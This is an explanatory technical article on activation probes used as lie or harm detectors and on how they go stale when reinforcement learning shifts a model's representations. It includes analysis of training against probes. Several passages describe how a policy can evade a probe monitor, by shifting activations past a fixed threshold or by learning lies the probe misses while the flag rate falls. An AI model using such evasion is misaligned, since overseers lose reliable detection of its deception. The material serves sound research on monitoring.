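# Retraining probes alongside a policy as its representations drift in reinforcement learning

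## Probes, policies and the training loop that joins them

A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and estimates some property from them, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is a lie. Researchers first built probes to study what neural networks represent, and Google now runs them as monitors on its Gemini models. A newer and more contested method uses the probe's output in training, so that the model learns to produce text to which the probe gives low scores.

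Training, however, changes the representations the probe reads. A developer can refit the probe during training, and the central question is whether the refitted probe still measures the property or the model drifts into a form that no probe of that kind can read. Nearly all the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. It comes from small models, and some of it comes from fine-tuning without reinforcement learning.

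### What a probe computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update to each token's vector and adds it. Engineers call the resulting running sum the residual stream. An activation is the value of that vector at a given layer and token.

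A linear probe turns an activation h into a single score:

z = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and b is a constant. One can picture w as a direction in the space of possible activations, and z as a measure of how far h lies along it.

Fitting w and b requires examples with known labels. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use the usual method to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They run labelled prompts through the model, save the activations at one layer near the middle, convert each probe score into a probability, and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The language model's weights don't change. The labelled set can be small. Wehner and Fritz (2025) used 500 samples for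 each probe in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*.

A text has many tokens, so each layer produces many activations, and studies differ in which ones the probe uses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, take the activation at the last token. Wehner and Fritz average over all generated tokens. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) scores every token separately and gives each one the label of the whole completion. Some probes are non-linear, with a small neural network or a learned weighting of tokens before the final score.

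Running a probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model already computes. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes classified about as well as a prompted Gemini model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### Thresholds and error rates

To turn a probe's scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every output that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of real positives (actual lies, say) that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Cundy and Gleave could raise their lie detector's true-positive rate from about 35% to 99.8% by letting its false-positive rate rise from 0 to 25%.

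Papers usually summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC (often written AUC), the area under the curve that plots true-positive rate against false-positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

Take five outputs. Two are lies, with scores of 3 and 1, and three are honest, with scores of 2, −1 and −2. Of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, the lie scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. No threshold entered that calculation. The flag rate, meaning the share of outputs that the probe marks as positive, depends on the threshold entirely:

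| Threshold and scores | Flag rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 | 60% | 100% | 33% | 0.83 |
| Threshold 2.5 | 20% | 50% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Threshold 0, every score lowered by 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.83 |

In the last row, the same two outputs are still lies and the probe still ranks the outputs as well as before, but all the scores have fallen below the threshold set earlier. Anyone who watched only the flag rate would wrongly conclude that the lying had stopped.

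AUROC can also understate how much a probe has degraded, because a monitor in practice has to work at a very low false-positive rate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested unchanged probes on models after routine updates. The harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC, but their true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of ten percentage points.

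### The training loop

Reinforcement learning of a language model starts from a model that can already write. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard loop. The model receives a prompt x and samples a completion y, and a scoring rule gives the whole completion a reward r(x, y). The training algorithm then changes the weights to make completions with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. Researchers call the model the policy, written π, because the algorithm adjusts π(y|x), the probability of each completion given the prompt. The loop repeats many times, and engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals.

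The reward can come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a probe. One common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several completions of the same prompt and compares each one's reward with those of the rest of the group. A completion with a middling reward therefore becomes more likely if the others were worse.

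Any reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a policy that chases it hard enough can end up with strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a price for straying from a reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over completions sampled from the policy. It is large when the policy gives high probability to text that the reference model considers very unlikely. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. GRPO originally included the KL penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work, such as that on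 GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omits it.

The KL penalty compares output probabilities. Two models can produce the same probabilities from different activations, so the penalty only indirectly restrains the activations that probes read.

Many experiments with probes in training also keep most of the model's weights fixed and use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021) to reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning. For a weight matrix W₀, the method keeps W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical in behavior to the original. Removing the adapter restores the original model and its activations, which is useful for comparing the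 policy with its starting point.

### Four places for a probe's score

Monitoring uses a probe's score without feeding it into training. In the monitoring system Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, a high score on a user's request can trigger a safeguard but does not change the model's weights.

A probe can also decide labels in preference learning, where a labeller marks the better of two responses and the policy learns to favour the marked ones. Cundy and Gleave gave their simulated labeller a lie detector. It scored a truthful answer at 1 point, a detected lie at −1 and an undetected lie at 2, because raters may like a pleasing falsehood they don't recognise as false. With those values, the labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. After labelling, the detector is no longer used in training. The policy learns from the labelled pairs either directly, through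 direct preference optimization (DPO), or through a reward model and GRPO.

A more direct arrangement makes the probe's score a term in the reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used this method to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model. When the policy retracts or corrects a doubtful claim, a probe grades the attempt. The reinforcement learning algorithm receives the grade as a number, without its gradient with respect to the activations, so sampling completions is the only way to discover which ones score well.

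Finally, the score can be a term in the loss, the function that training minimises. Wehner and Fritz added a toxicity probe's output to the language-modelling loss and let the gradient pass through the probe into the model. For a linear probe, the derivative of z with respect to h is w, so every update includes the exact direction in which to move the activations to lower the score, regardless of the effect on the text. Researchers disagree about how much safer it is to use the score without passing its gradient to the model.

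### Why use such a signal at all

Some properties are hard to judge from a model's output. A false answer reads much the same whether the model lacks the fact or represents it but misstates it. Wehner and Fritz motivate their work with honesty, although for convenience they ran their experiments on toxicity, which a text classifier detects well. Human raters make the problem worse when they reward answers that look right to them. Probes seem to offer a way around this, since earlier lie detectors built on activations reached AUROCs above 0.99 on data similar to their training data.

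The other reason is cost. Prasad and colleagues needed a large model with web search to verify the claims in a long answer, which may contain many. With probes trained to imitate that grader, each graded correction cost about a ninetieth as much.

None of this removes the incentive to deceive. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that in their set-up the best policy is still to lie wherever the detector will miss the lie and the labeller will like it. How much the policy deceives therefore depends on which lies the detector misses, and that can change during training.

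### A probe for a model that no longer exists

Let θ₀ be the model's weights when a researcher fits the probe, and θₜ the weights after t steps of training. The probe's w and b are fitted to activations from θ₀ but applied to activations from θₜ. The average score can fall over training for two reasons. The policy may write text with fewer lies, as intended, or the same text may now produce different activations, lowering the score without changing the behaviour.

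One way to avoid the second possibility is to keep a copy of the original model, run the policy's text through it, and apply the probe there, as Prasad and colleagues do to compute their rewards. The probe then always matches the activations, but those activations show how the original model processes the text, so the probe can't detect anything new inside the policy that doesn't affect its text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* instead refits the probe after every model update, running the same labelled texts through the current weights and starting from the previous probe.

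How much a probe needs retraining depends on how far the model has moved. Duan took probes for four properties, including harmfulness and the presence of personal data, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of two models with roughly 2 and 7 billion parameters. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, and in about one case in seven the AUROC ended below 0.70. The LoRA adapters were trained for tasks such as instruction following and refusal, without reinforcement learning or a probe in the training signal.

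*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary comparison of four base models with versions trained from them by reinforcement learning alone. The activations were nearly identical (average cosine similarity of 0.9998 or higher, where 1 means the same direction), and the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. The paper leaves these checkpoints out of its main analysis because a model that has barely changed cannot be used to test whether a probe survives change.

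## How a probe goes stale when the model changes

Further training can lower a probe's accuracy in four ways. First, all the activations may shift together, which moves the scores relative to the threshold. Setting a new threshold corrects this. Second, the activations may rotate or stretch, so that the property lies along a different direction from the one the probe reads. A rotation requires fitting a new direction. Third, the model may stop encoding the property in a form that this kind of probe can read, in which case refitting doesn't help. Fourth, the model may process any given text much as before but now write or receive texts unlike those used to fit the probe.

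### Drift as a change of coordinates

Suppose a text produced the activation h in the model on which someone fitted the probe, and produces h′ in the current model. An affine map is the simplest description of drift that covers both shifts and rotations:

h′ = Ah + c

Here A is a square matrix that rotates, stretches or mixes the coordinates, and c is a vector that the map adds to every activation. Putting h′ into the probe's formula gives

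w·h′ + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (b + w·c)

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The old probe on the new model therefore gives the same scores as a different probe on the old model, one with direction Aᵀw and constant b + w·c.

The shift c adds the same amount, w·c, to every text's score. This can push every score across the threshold, but it doesn't change the AUROC. The matrix A does more damage because it changes the direction the probe reads, which changes how the texts are ranked.

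If A is invertible, some linear probe on the new activations reproduces the old scores exactly. Its direction is w* = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and its constant is b − w*·c. If A is not invertible, it maps at least one direction to zero, and the layer loses anything the model encoded only along that direction. Real drift need not be affine, but affine maps have accounted for much of it in experiments.

### A worked example

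In a toy example, activations have two coordinates and a lie detector has w = (1, 0), b = 0 and a threshold of 0, so its score is the first coordinate. Lies centre on (2, 0) and honest answers on (−2, 0), and each coordinate has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true-positive rate is Φ(2), or 0.98, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The difference between the scores of a random lie and a random honest answer has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(4/√2), or 0.998.

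The table shows what happens to this detector under several changes, next to a fresh probe fitted from scratch on the changed activations.

| Change | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | AUROC, old probe | AUROC, fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Shift by (−3, 0) | 0.16 | below 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
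| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| First coordinate gains three times the second | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| Both classes centre on (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Subtler lies, centred on (0.5, 0) | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The shift leaves the lies centred on a score of −1, below the threshold, so the detector catches only 16% of them. It still ranks examples as well as before, and adding 3 to b would fully repair it. An equally long shift of (0, −3) would not have affected the scores. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that when training penalises the score of a probe with fixed weights, a shift like this can be enough to evade the probe.

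After a rotation by θ, the separation along w is cos θ times the original. Small rotations therefore lower the AUROC only slightly, and even at 60 degrees it would be 0.92. At 90 degrees both classes have an average score of 0 and the old probe does no better than chance, although a new probe with w = (0, 1) separates them as well as before. Past 90 degrees the old probe would rank lies below honest answers.

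In the row where three times the second coordinate is added to the first, the class centres stay where they were, but the second coordinate adds noise to the score. No rotation undoes this, but a fresh probe with w = (1, −3) can, by subtracting that noise. Once the two classes share a centre, no direction separates them, and the information is lost.

The last row involves no change in the model. The lies score lower because they have become subtler, perhaps with the policy now writing half-truths instead of plain falsehoods. Refitting improves the threshold but can't restore the AUROC, since these lies really are closer to the honest answers.

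### The same behaviour from different activations

Large changes in the activations need not show up in anything the model writes. Each layer reads the residual stream by multiplying it by weight matrices. Let Q be a rotation, and suppose training turns the stream from h into Qh while turning every matrix W that reads it into WQ⁻¹. The layer then computes WQ⁻¹Qh, which equals Wh, exactly as before. If the matrices that write to the stream turn in the same way, the whole network gives every text the same probability as it did originally. (Many models divide the stream by its overall length before reading it, but a rotation doesn't alter length, and the weights can absorb any further scaling.)

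In the two-dimensional example, later layers that used to read the first coordinate would now read the second. The model would tell the same lies in the same places, but the old probe would no longer detect them. A new probe that read the second coordinate would detect them as easily as the old probe once did.

The training loss and the KL penalty are the same for every choice of Q, so neither keeps the weights in their original coordinates. Real training is unlikely to follow this symmetry exactly, and it usually changes behaviour too. But a change in the activations does not by itself show that behaviour has changed. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) makes the same point about cosine similarity, noting that it measures geometry and that a rotated representation can still implement the same algorithm.

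### How badly unchanged probes fail

Probes can fail quickly when a model is trained further. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes that were left unchanged while a model continued training fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs. The paper is mainly about models that explain their own activations in words, and it uses probes to check the explanations. Its models were small, including eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on synthetic stories and Pythia-160M, and the training involved no reinforcement learning.

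Duan found much milder losses in a benchmark of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of the four properties, Duan fitted linear probes at the last token of the prompt in six layers, with five probes per layer on different subsamples of the data, and then froze them. Duan tested the frozen probes after each of twelve updates: five forms of quantization, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter, which is a LoRA adapter trained on top of a 4-bit model. Some quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe. Duan used the same labeled test prompts for every update, so a change in the texts can't explain the losses.

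The damage depended heavily on the property. These figures pool all the updates, including the nearly harmless quantizations:

| Property of the prompt | Median AUROC before | Median change | Lost 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal data | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| High stakes (synthetic prompts) | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
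| Unsafe, or only sounds unsafe | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

Duan suggests that a narrow detail, such as whether a text contains a particular kind of personal information, may lie along directions in which activations vary little, which would make it easier for fine-tuning to displace than a broad theme like harmfulness. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model on texts with personal data, which probably made the problem worse. But training on a behaviour doesn't always break the related probe. Several adapters trained refusal and safety behaviour, and the probe that separates unsafe requests from merely alarming ones degraded only slightly.

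The median gap between versions with the adapter merged into the weights and versions with it unmerged was zero, so the damage comes from the change in the weights and not from how the software applies it. QLoRA did the most damage, with 54% of combinations losing 0.05 or more, although the kind of quantization it builds on did little harm by itself.

Duan's main results are for probes that read prompts, but a probe in a reinforcement learning loop usually reads the policy's completions. In a smaller check on 12 combinations, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on responses and by 0.030 for probes on prompts. The benchmark may therefore understate how much probes degrade in a training loop.

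### When a rotated direction does little harm

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives a more reassuring result. The paper fits a probe for unsafe requests to each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applies each probe unchanged to two models derived from that base. One is a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model. The other is the developer's chat model, whose training, at least in Llama's case, included reinforcement learning from human feedback.

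The paper measures rotation by comparing the directions from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt before and after the change. These directions turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

The cosine rule from the worked example predicts that the probes would keep 82 to 86% of the separation available in the distilled models, but they kept 88 to 98%. A possible reason is that part of the rotation was in directions that do not affect the probe's score, which can easily happen in a space with thousands of dimensions. The paper treats this as an exploratory finding. It also reports that distillation rotated 38 comparison directions, built from labels unrelated to safety such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to the safety direction. The size of the angle was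 a poor guide to whether the probe still worked.

The choice of probes helps reconcile this with Duan's figure of 43% for LoRA. *Linear Probes Transfer* picks the most accurate layer and averages over eight tokens, whereas Duan reads a single token and includes layers as early as the fourth in the totals. Both studies also use the XSTest test prompts, and Duan's probe on those prompts was the most stable of the four. Probes for broad distinctions at well-chosen layers may therefore survive a good deal of fine-tuning while other probes on the same model fail.

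If the angle is a poor guide, other information may still help predict which probes will go stale. Duan trained statistical models to predict how much AUROC a probe would lose, using facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the spread of the original activations. For kinds of update absent from the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 when average losses from similar cases served as the predictions. For an unfamiliar language model, the advantage nearly vanished, at 0.67 against 0.64, which is unsurprising with only two language models to learn from. Duan recommends using these predictions to decide which probes to check first, but not as a substitute for checking them.

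### Repair without labels

If drift is roughly affine, a developer can undo it without labelling any texts for the property the probe detects. They run the same texts through the old and new models, then fit an affine map that takes each new activation h′ approximately to the corresponding old activation h. The old probe then scores the mapped activations. This requires the old model or its saved activations on those texts. With LoRA, switching off the adapter recovers the old model.

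Dingeto fitted such maps on about 7,000 pairs of activations and restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. Six of these cases paired models trained from different random seeds, where a probe from one model does not work on the other without a map. Only the remaining three tested drift within a single model, by carrying a probe forward to a later checkpoint.

Dingeto also tested how complicated the map has to be. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost performance. Maps of rank 1 or 4, meaning those limited to that many independent directions, recovered almost nothing. Nearly full recovery required a non-rotational change of rank 16 to 64. The drift therefore included a good deal of stretching and mixing, like the leak in the worked example, spread over dozens of directions. These results come from only three pairs of models, and further training was the cause of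 the probe's staleness in just one pair.

Duan tested the same repair on 216 combinations. In 105 of them the probe hadn't lost enough to need repair, and the map repaired all of the other 111. The hardest case was personal data, where the frozen probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC. After realignment they scored 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs both made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing the texts correctly. In a separate check, retraining the probes on labelled activations from the new model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, which again suggests that the information was still there but represented differently.

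Duan's definition of a repair was generous, though, since it counted any probe that regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. The median results are much better than that, but AUROC can understate losses at low false-positive rates.

A further limitation is that training can change the property a probe is meant to detect. It doesn't affect whether a prompt contains personal data, but whether a model is lying depends partly on what the model represents as true. If training taught the policy that a claim is false, its activations on that claim should change, and so should the probe's output. Fitting a map to reproduce the old activations would tend to remove that change as error. How much it would remove depends on how many of the fitted texts show the same change, and the experiments on properties of prompts don't test this.

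### When the information is gone

Dingeto found a case in which refitting didn't help. One of the training objectives in the study pulled each activation towards a reconstruction of itself made from a verbal explanation. The reconstruction leaves details out, so the training erased them from the activations. At every strength of the objective Dingeto tried, probes could no longer read facts about the stories, and freshly fitted probes failed too. The model's ability to predict text stayed the same, so a developer who monitored only general performance would have missed the loss.

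Information can also fade gradually. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with auxiliary heads that kept certain words readable from its activations, then continued training without the heads. Before the further training, a fresh probe identified the word eight positions back, from 64 candidates, with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, close to the 14% for a model that never had the heads. Because Dingeto refitted the probe each time, a stale direction can't explain the drop. Editing this information in the activations barely changed the output, so the model seems to have made almost no use of it, which may be why it faded so fast.

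All these probes were linear, so their failure shows only that no single direction carried the information any longer. A non-linear probe might still have found some of it. In practice, a claim that information is gone applies only to the class of probes tested.

### When the texts change

A probe can perform worse on new prompts even when the model hasn't changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* fits its probes on XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing a computer process. It then tests them on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the same base models, AUROC fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84.

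Thresholds fared worse. One that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench, because the toxic requests received lower scores overall. A shift in the activations would change flag rates in the same way, but here the model's weights were identical.

The new prompts lowered each probe's AUROC by 0.09 to 0.24, whereas moving a probe to a descendant of its model never lowered it by more than 0.015 on either set of prompts. For probes like these, changing the texts did far more harm than changing the model. That matters in reinforcement learning because the policy writes the texts, and its style changes during training. Even a probe whose direction stays stable is applied to completions that weren't available when it was fitted. Running the same labelled texts through every checkpoint isolates the effect of changes in the model, and the tests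 that distinguish the causes rely on such comparisons.

### Drift under reinforcement learning

Apart from those on chat models, whose training was mixed, the measurements so far come from fine-tuning, distillation or continued training. Less evidence comes directly from reinforcement learning, and the results conflict on how far the activations move.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems, with 13 checkpoints. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint would number their features arbitrarily, so the team trained a single one per layer on activations from all the checkpoints together. Each dictionary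 has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Because the dictionary is fixed, a given feature refers to the same direction throughout training.

The set of active features changed steadily. Its overlap with the original model's set fell from 1.0 to 0.716, where overlap is the number of features active in both sets divided by the number active in either. Drift was greatest near the output of the 28-layer model. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, and 0.060 at layer 27. Elsewhere the paper lists changes of up to 0.81 for single features in GRPO runs, so the comparison between layers is more informative than the absolute values.

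Du and colleagues describe the drift as small and gradual, with most of it in about ten features. The strengthened features respond to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the marks that set off formulas, while some of the weakened ones respond to the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. If other rewards produce a similar pattern, a probe would need its first check early in training.

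The study didn't test a safety probe, and the overlap doesn't show how well one would work. A probe whose direction avoids the ten most altered features might be unaffected. The dictionary also leaves about half of the activation variance unexplained, so a probe may be affected by changes that this method misses.

Nabi reports much larger movement in a public version of Qwen3-0.6B trained with GRPO on school mathematics problems. The test set had 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions, matched roughly for length. Nabi computed the direction separating the two groups before and after training. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees. The activations moved by an average cosine distance of 0.01 at the first layer and 0.51 at the last. Freshly fitted probes separated the groups perfectly both before and after training,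 with an AUROC of 1.00.

That AUROC comes from probes fitted on the new checkpoint, so it shows that the information survived but not how well the old probe would have worked. The distinction was also an easy one, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.99. The rotation may be less certain than it looks, because Nabi compares unscaled activations, in which a few very large coordinates can dominate a cosine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that unscaled cosines in one of its models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were used. Nabi also didn't train the checkpoint, so the study couldn't control what else might differ between it and the base model.

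At the other extreme, activations had barely moved in the *Linear Probes Transfer* checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone. The paper connects this with an earlier finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only about 5 to 30% of a language model's parameters. The studies differ in model size, training and the tokens they measure, any of which could explain part of the difference in results. On present evidence, a developer can't assume either that reinforcement learning leaves a probe intact or that it ruins one.

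Overall drift is not enough to choose a layer for a probe, because a layer whose activations move little overall can still be one where the property of interest changes direction. Overall drift was largest near the output in both Du and colleagues' study and Nabi's, which alone would favour probes at earlier layers. But the direction that separates Nabi's two groups turned most in the middle of the network, around layer 15 of 28, and partly recovered later. Duan likewise found that QLoRA did the most damage to probes at middle layers.

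In both GRPO studies, the model learned from mathematics problems and no probe's score was part of the reward, so the drift they measured was a by-product of the mathematics training.

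## What pushes a model away from a probe

Drift that comes from the task alone, as in the GRPO runs on mathematics problems, can make a probe useless. But it has no built-in tendency to lower the probe's score, because nothing in the updates depends on the probe's direction w. If the drift were random, it would barely change the score, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with w.

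Once the probe's score is used in training, the algorithm works on the activations behind the text if the gradient passes through the probe, and on the text itself otherwise.

### Two gradients from one penalty

Let s(x, y) be the probe's score for completion y to prompt x, computed from the policy's own activations. The average score over everything the policy might write is

S = Σ π(y|x) · s(x, y)

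where the sum runs over all completions y. The policy's weights appear twice in this formula. They determine how probable each completion is, and they determine the activations that the probe reads when the model processes it. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, the product rule gives

∇S = Σ [ s · ∇π + π · ∇s ]

Since ∇π equals π · ∇log π, both parts become averages over completions sampled from the policy:

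∇S = E[ s · ∇log π(y|x) ] + E[ ∇s ]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this two-part formula for any loss that depends on the weights through both random sampling and direct calculation.

The part containing ∇log π can be called the selection term. For each sampled completion, ∇log π is the change in the weights that most increases that completion's probability. Multiplying it by s and subtracting the result makes high-scoring completions less likely. This term uses only the score's value, so the update would be the same if a person had typed the score in. Algorithms such as GRPO first subtract an average from the score, which reduces noise.

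The other part, E[∇s], which can be called the direct term, measures how changes to the model's weights would change the score of a fixed text. For a linear probe, computing it means backpropagating w through the network. Only the layers below the probe receive this gradient, because later layers don't affect the activation the probe reads.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trains on the direct term without the selection term. It samples completions from the current policy, treats their text as fixed, and adds max(0, 1 + z) to the loss for each token, where z is the probe's score. This penalty pushes z down until it reaches −1. It doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so behaviour changes only if the altered weights produce different text.

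Detaching the probe removes the direct term. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes a detached value as the output of a function that returns its input unchanged but has a gradient of zero everywhere. At each step, the algorithm then follows the gradient of a similar objective in which every text keeps its present score, rather than the gradient of S. With a frozen reader the two gradients are the same, because the reader's weights never change and ∇s is already zero.

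The two terms also differ in how much information they give the algorithm. A detached probe supplies one number for a whole completion, whereas differentiating through the probe supplies thousands of numbers for every token. As Schulman and colleagues note, the selection term needs only sampled values, so it works even when the loss function is discontinuous. A developer can therefore use a yes-or-no flag as the reward, even though it has no useful derivative. However, the selection term is noisy, and the noise often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables.

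### The effect on a text that stays the same

Suppose a researcher saves a lie and measures its probe score before and after one small training step. Let η be the step size and λ the weight of the penalty.

If the step uses the direct term for that text, the weights change by −ηλ∇s, and the score changes by approximately

−ηλ · |∇s|²

A squared length is never negative, so the score falls whenever the weights have any influence on it.

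If the probe is detached, the step depends on whichever completion y the policy happened to sample. The probe's contribution to the weight change is −ηλ(s − s̄)∇log π(y|x), where s̄ is the average score. The score of the saved lie, y′, therefore changes by approximately

−ηλ · (s(x, y) − s̄) · [∇s(x, y′) · ∇log π(y|x)]

The dot product in square brackets can be positive or negative. It would be zero if the weight changes that affect the score were unrelated to those that affect the probability of y, but this is rarely exactly true in a network that uses the same weights for both. A detached probe therefore usually changes the activations of a fixed text, but the formula doesn't imply that the score will generally fall.

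If the residual stream rotates by Q, as in the previous section, and the weights compensate, every output keeps its probability. Moving the weights gradually along that path doesn't change log π, so ∇log π has no component in that direction and the selection term can't push the model along it. The direct term can, because the probe's score changes as the stream rotates. The claim about the selection term holds exactly only for plain gradient steps. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can introduce some movement along the path.

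| Use of the probe | What it contributes to an update | Effect on the score of a fixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | Nothing | Rises or falls with drift from the task |
| Detached, reading the policy | The reward for sampled texts | Rises or falls as a side effect |
| Detached, on a frozen reader | The reward for sampled texts | None, because the reader doesn't change |
| In the loss | The direction in which to move activations | Falls, for small steps |

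### The dispute over detached probes

The case for detached probes can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the weights by taking the gradient of the log-probability of sampled text and multiplying it by a number.
2. The probe's score affects that number and nothing else in the update.
3. Because the score is detached, no derivative of the score with respect to the activations enters the update.
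4. A change that alters activations but leaves the probability of every output the same therefore receives no gradient, even if it would lower the score.

A detached probe changes the activations only indirectly, by making some outputs more likely than others.

The derivation supports all four premises for the algorithms now common in language-model training, including GRPO, but the premises don't hold for reinforcement learning in general. Deterministic policy-gradient methods, for example, rely on the kind of derivative that detaching removes.

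Critics accept that the gradient is missing but think supporters overstate how much this matters. Reinforcement learning is meant for problems where no useful gradient is available, and it still finds high-reward behaviour. A lie that the probe misses keeps whatever reward it brings and avoids the penalty. If the policy ever produces such a lie, the algorithm will make it more common. Slower learning may not help, because the algorithm also takes longer to suppress the lies the probe catches, which gives the policy more time to produce ones it misses. Critics also reject the separation between policy and activations. The activations produce each token, and each token feeds into later activations, so rewarding an output also rewards the internal process that led to it.

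Supporters reply that this conflates two kinds of evasion, changing the output and changing how the policy represents it. The reward favours outputs that the probe doesn't flag. For a given output, though, it doesn't favour one representation over another, and the rotation shows that the representation can change while the output stays the same.

A small example helps show how much the critics' point matters. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers to a question are honest, 39% are a lie that the probe flags, and 1% are a different lie that it misses. A labeller who likes both lies gives each a reward of 1 and the honest answer 0. The probe subtracts 2 from every lie it flags, so the totals are 0 for honesty, −1 for a flagged lie and 1 for a missed lie.

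With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| KL strength β | Honest | Flagged lie | Missed lie | All lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 40% |
| 1 | 78% | 19% | 4% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 0.1% | 71% | 71% |

Weakening the KL penalty from 1 to 0.5 reduces total lying, but weakening it further to 0.2 raises it to 71%, while the flag rate falls almost to zero. The probe is as accurate as before on each kind of answer, but the policy now mostly gives the kind that the probe already got wrong. This shift doesn't require the activations for any given text to change.

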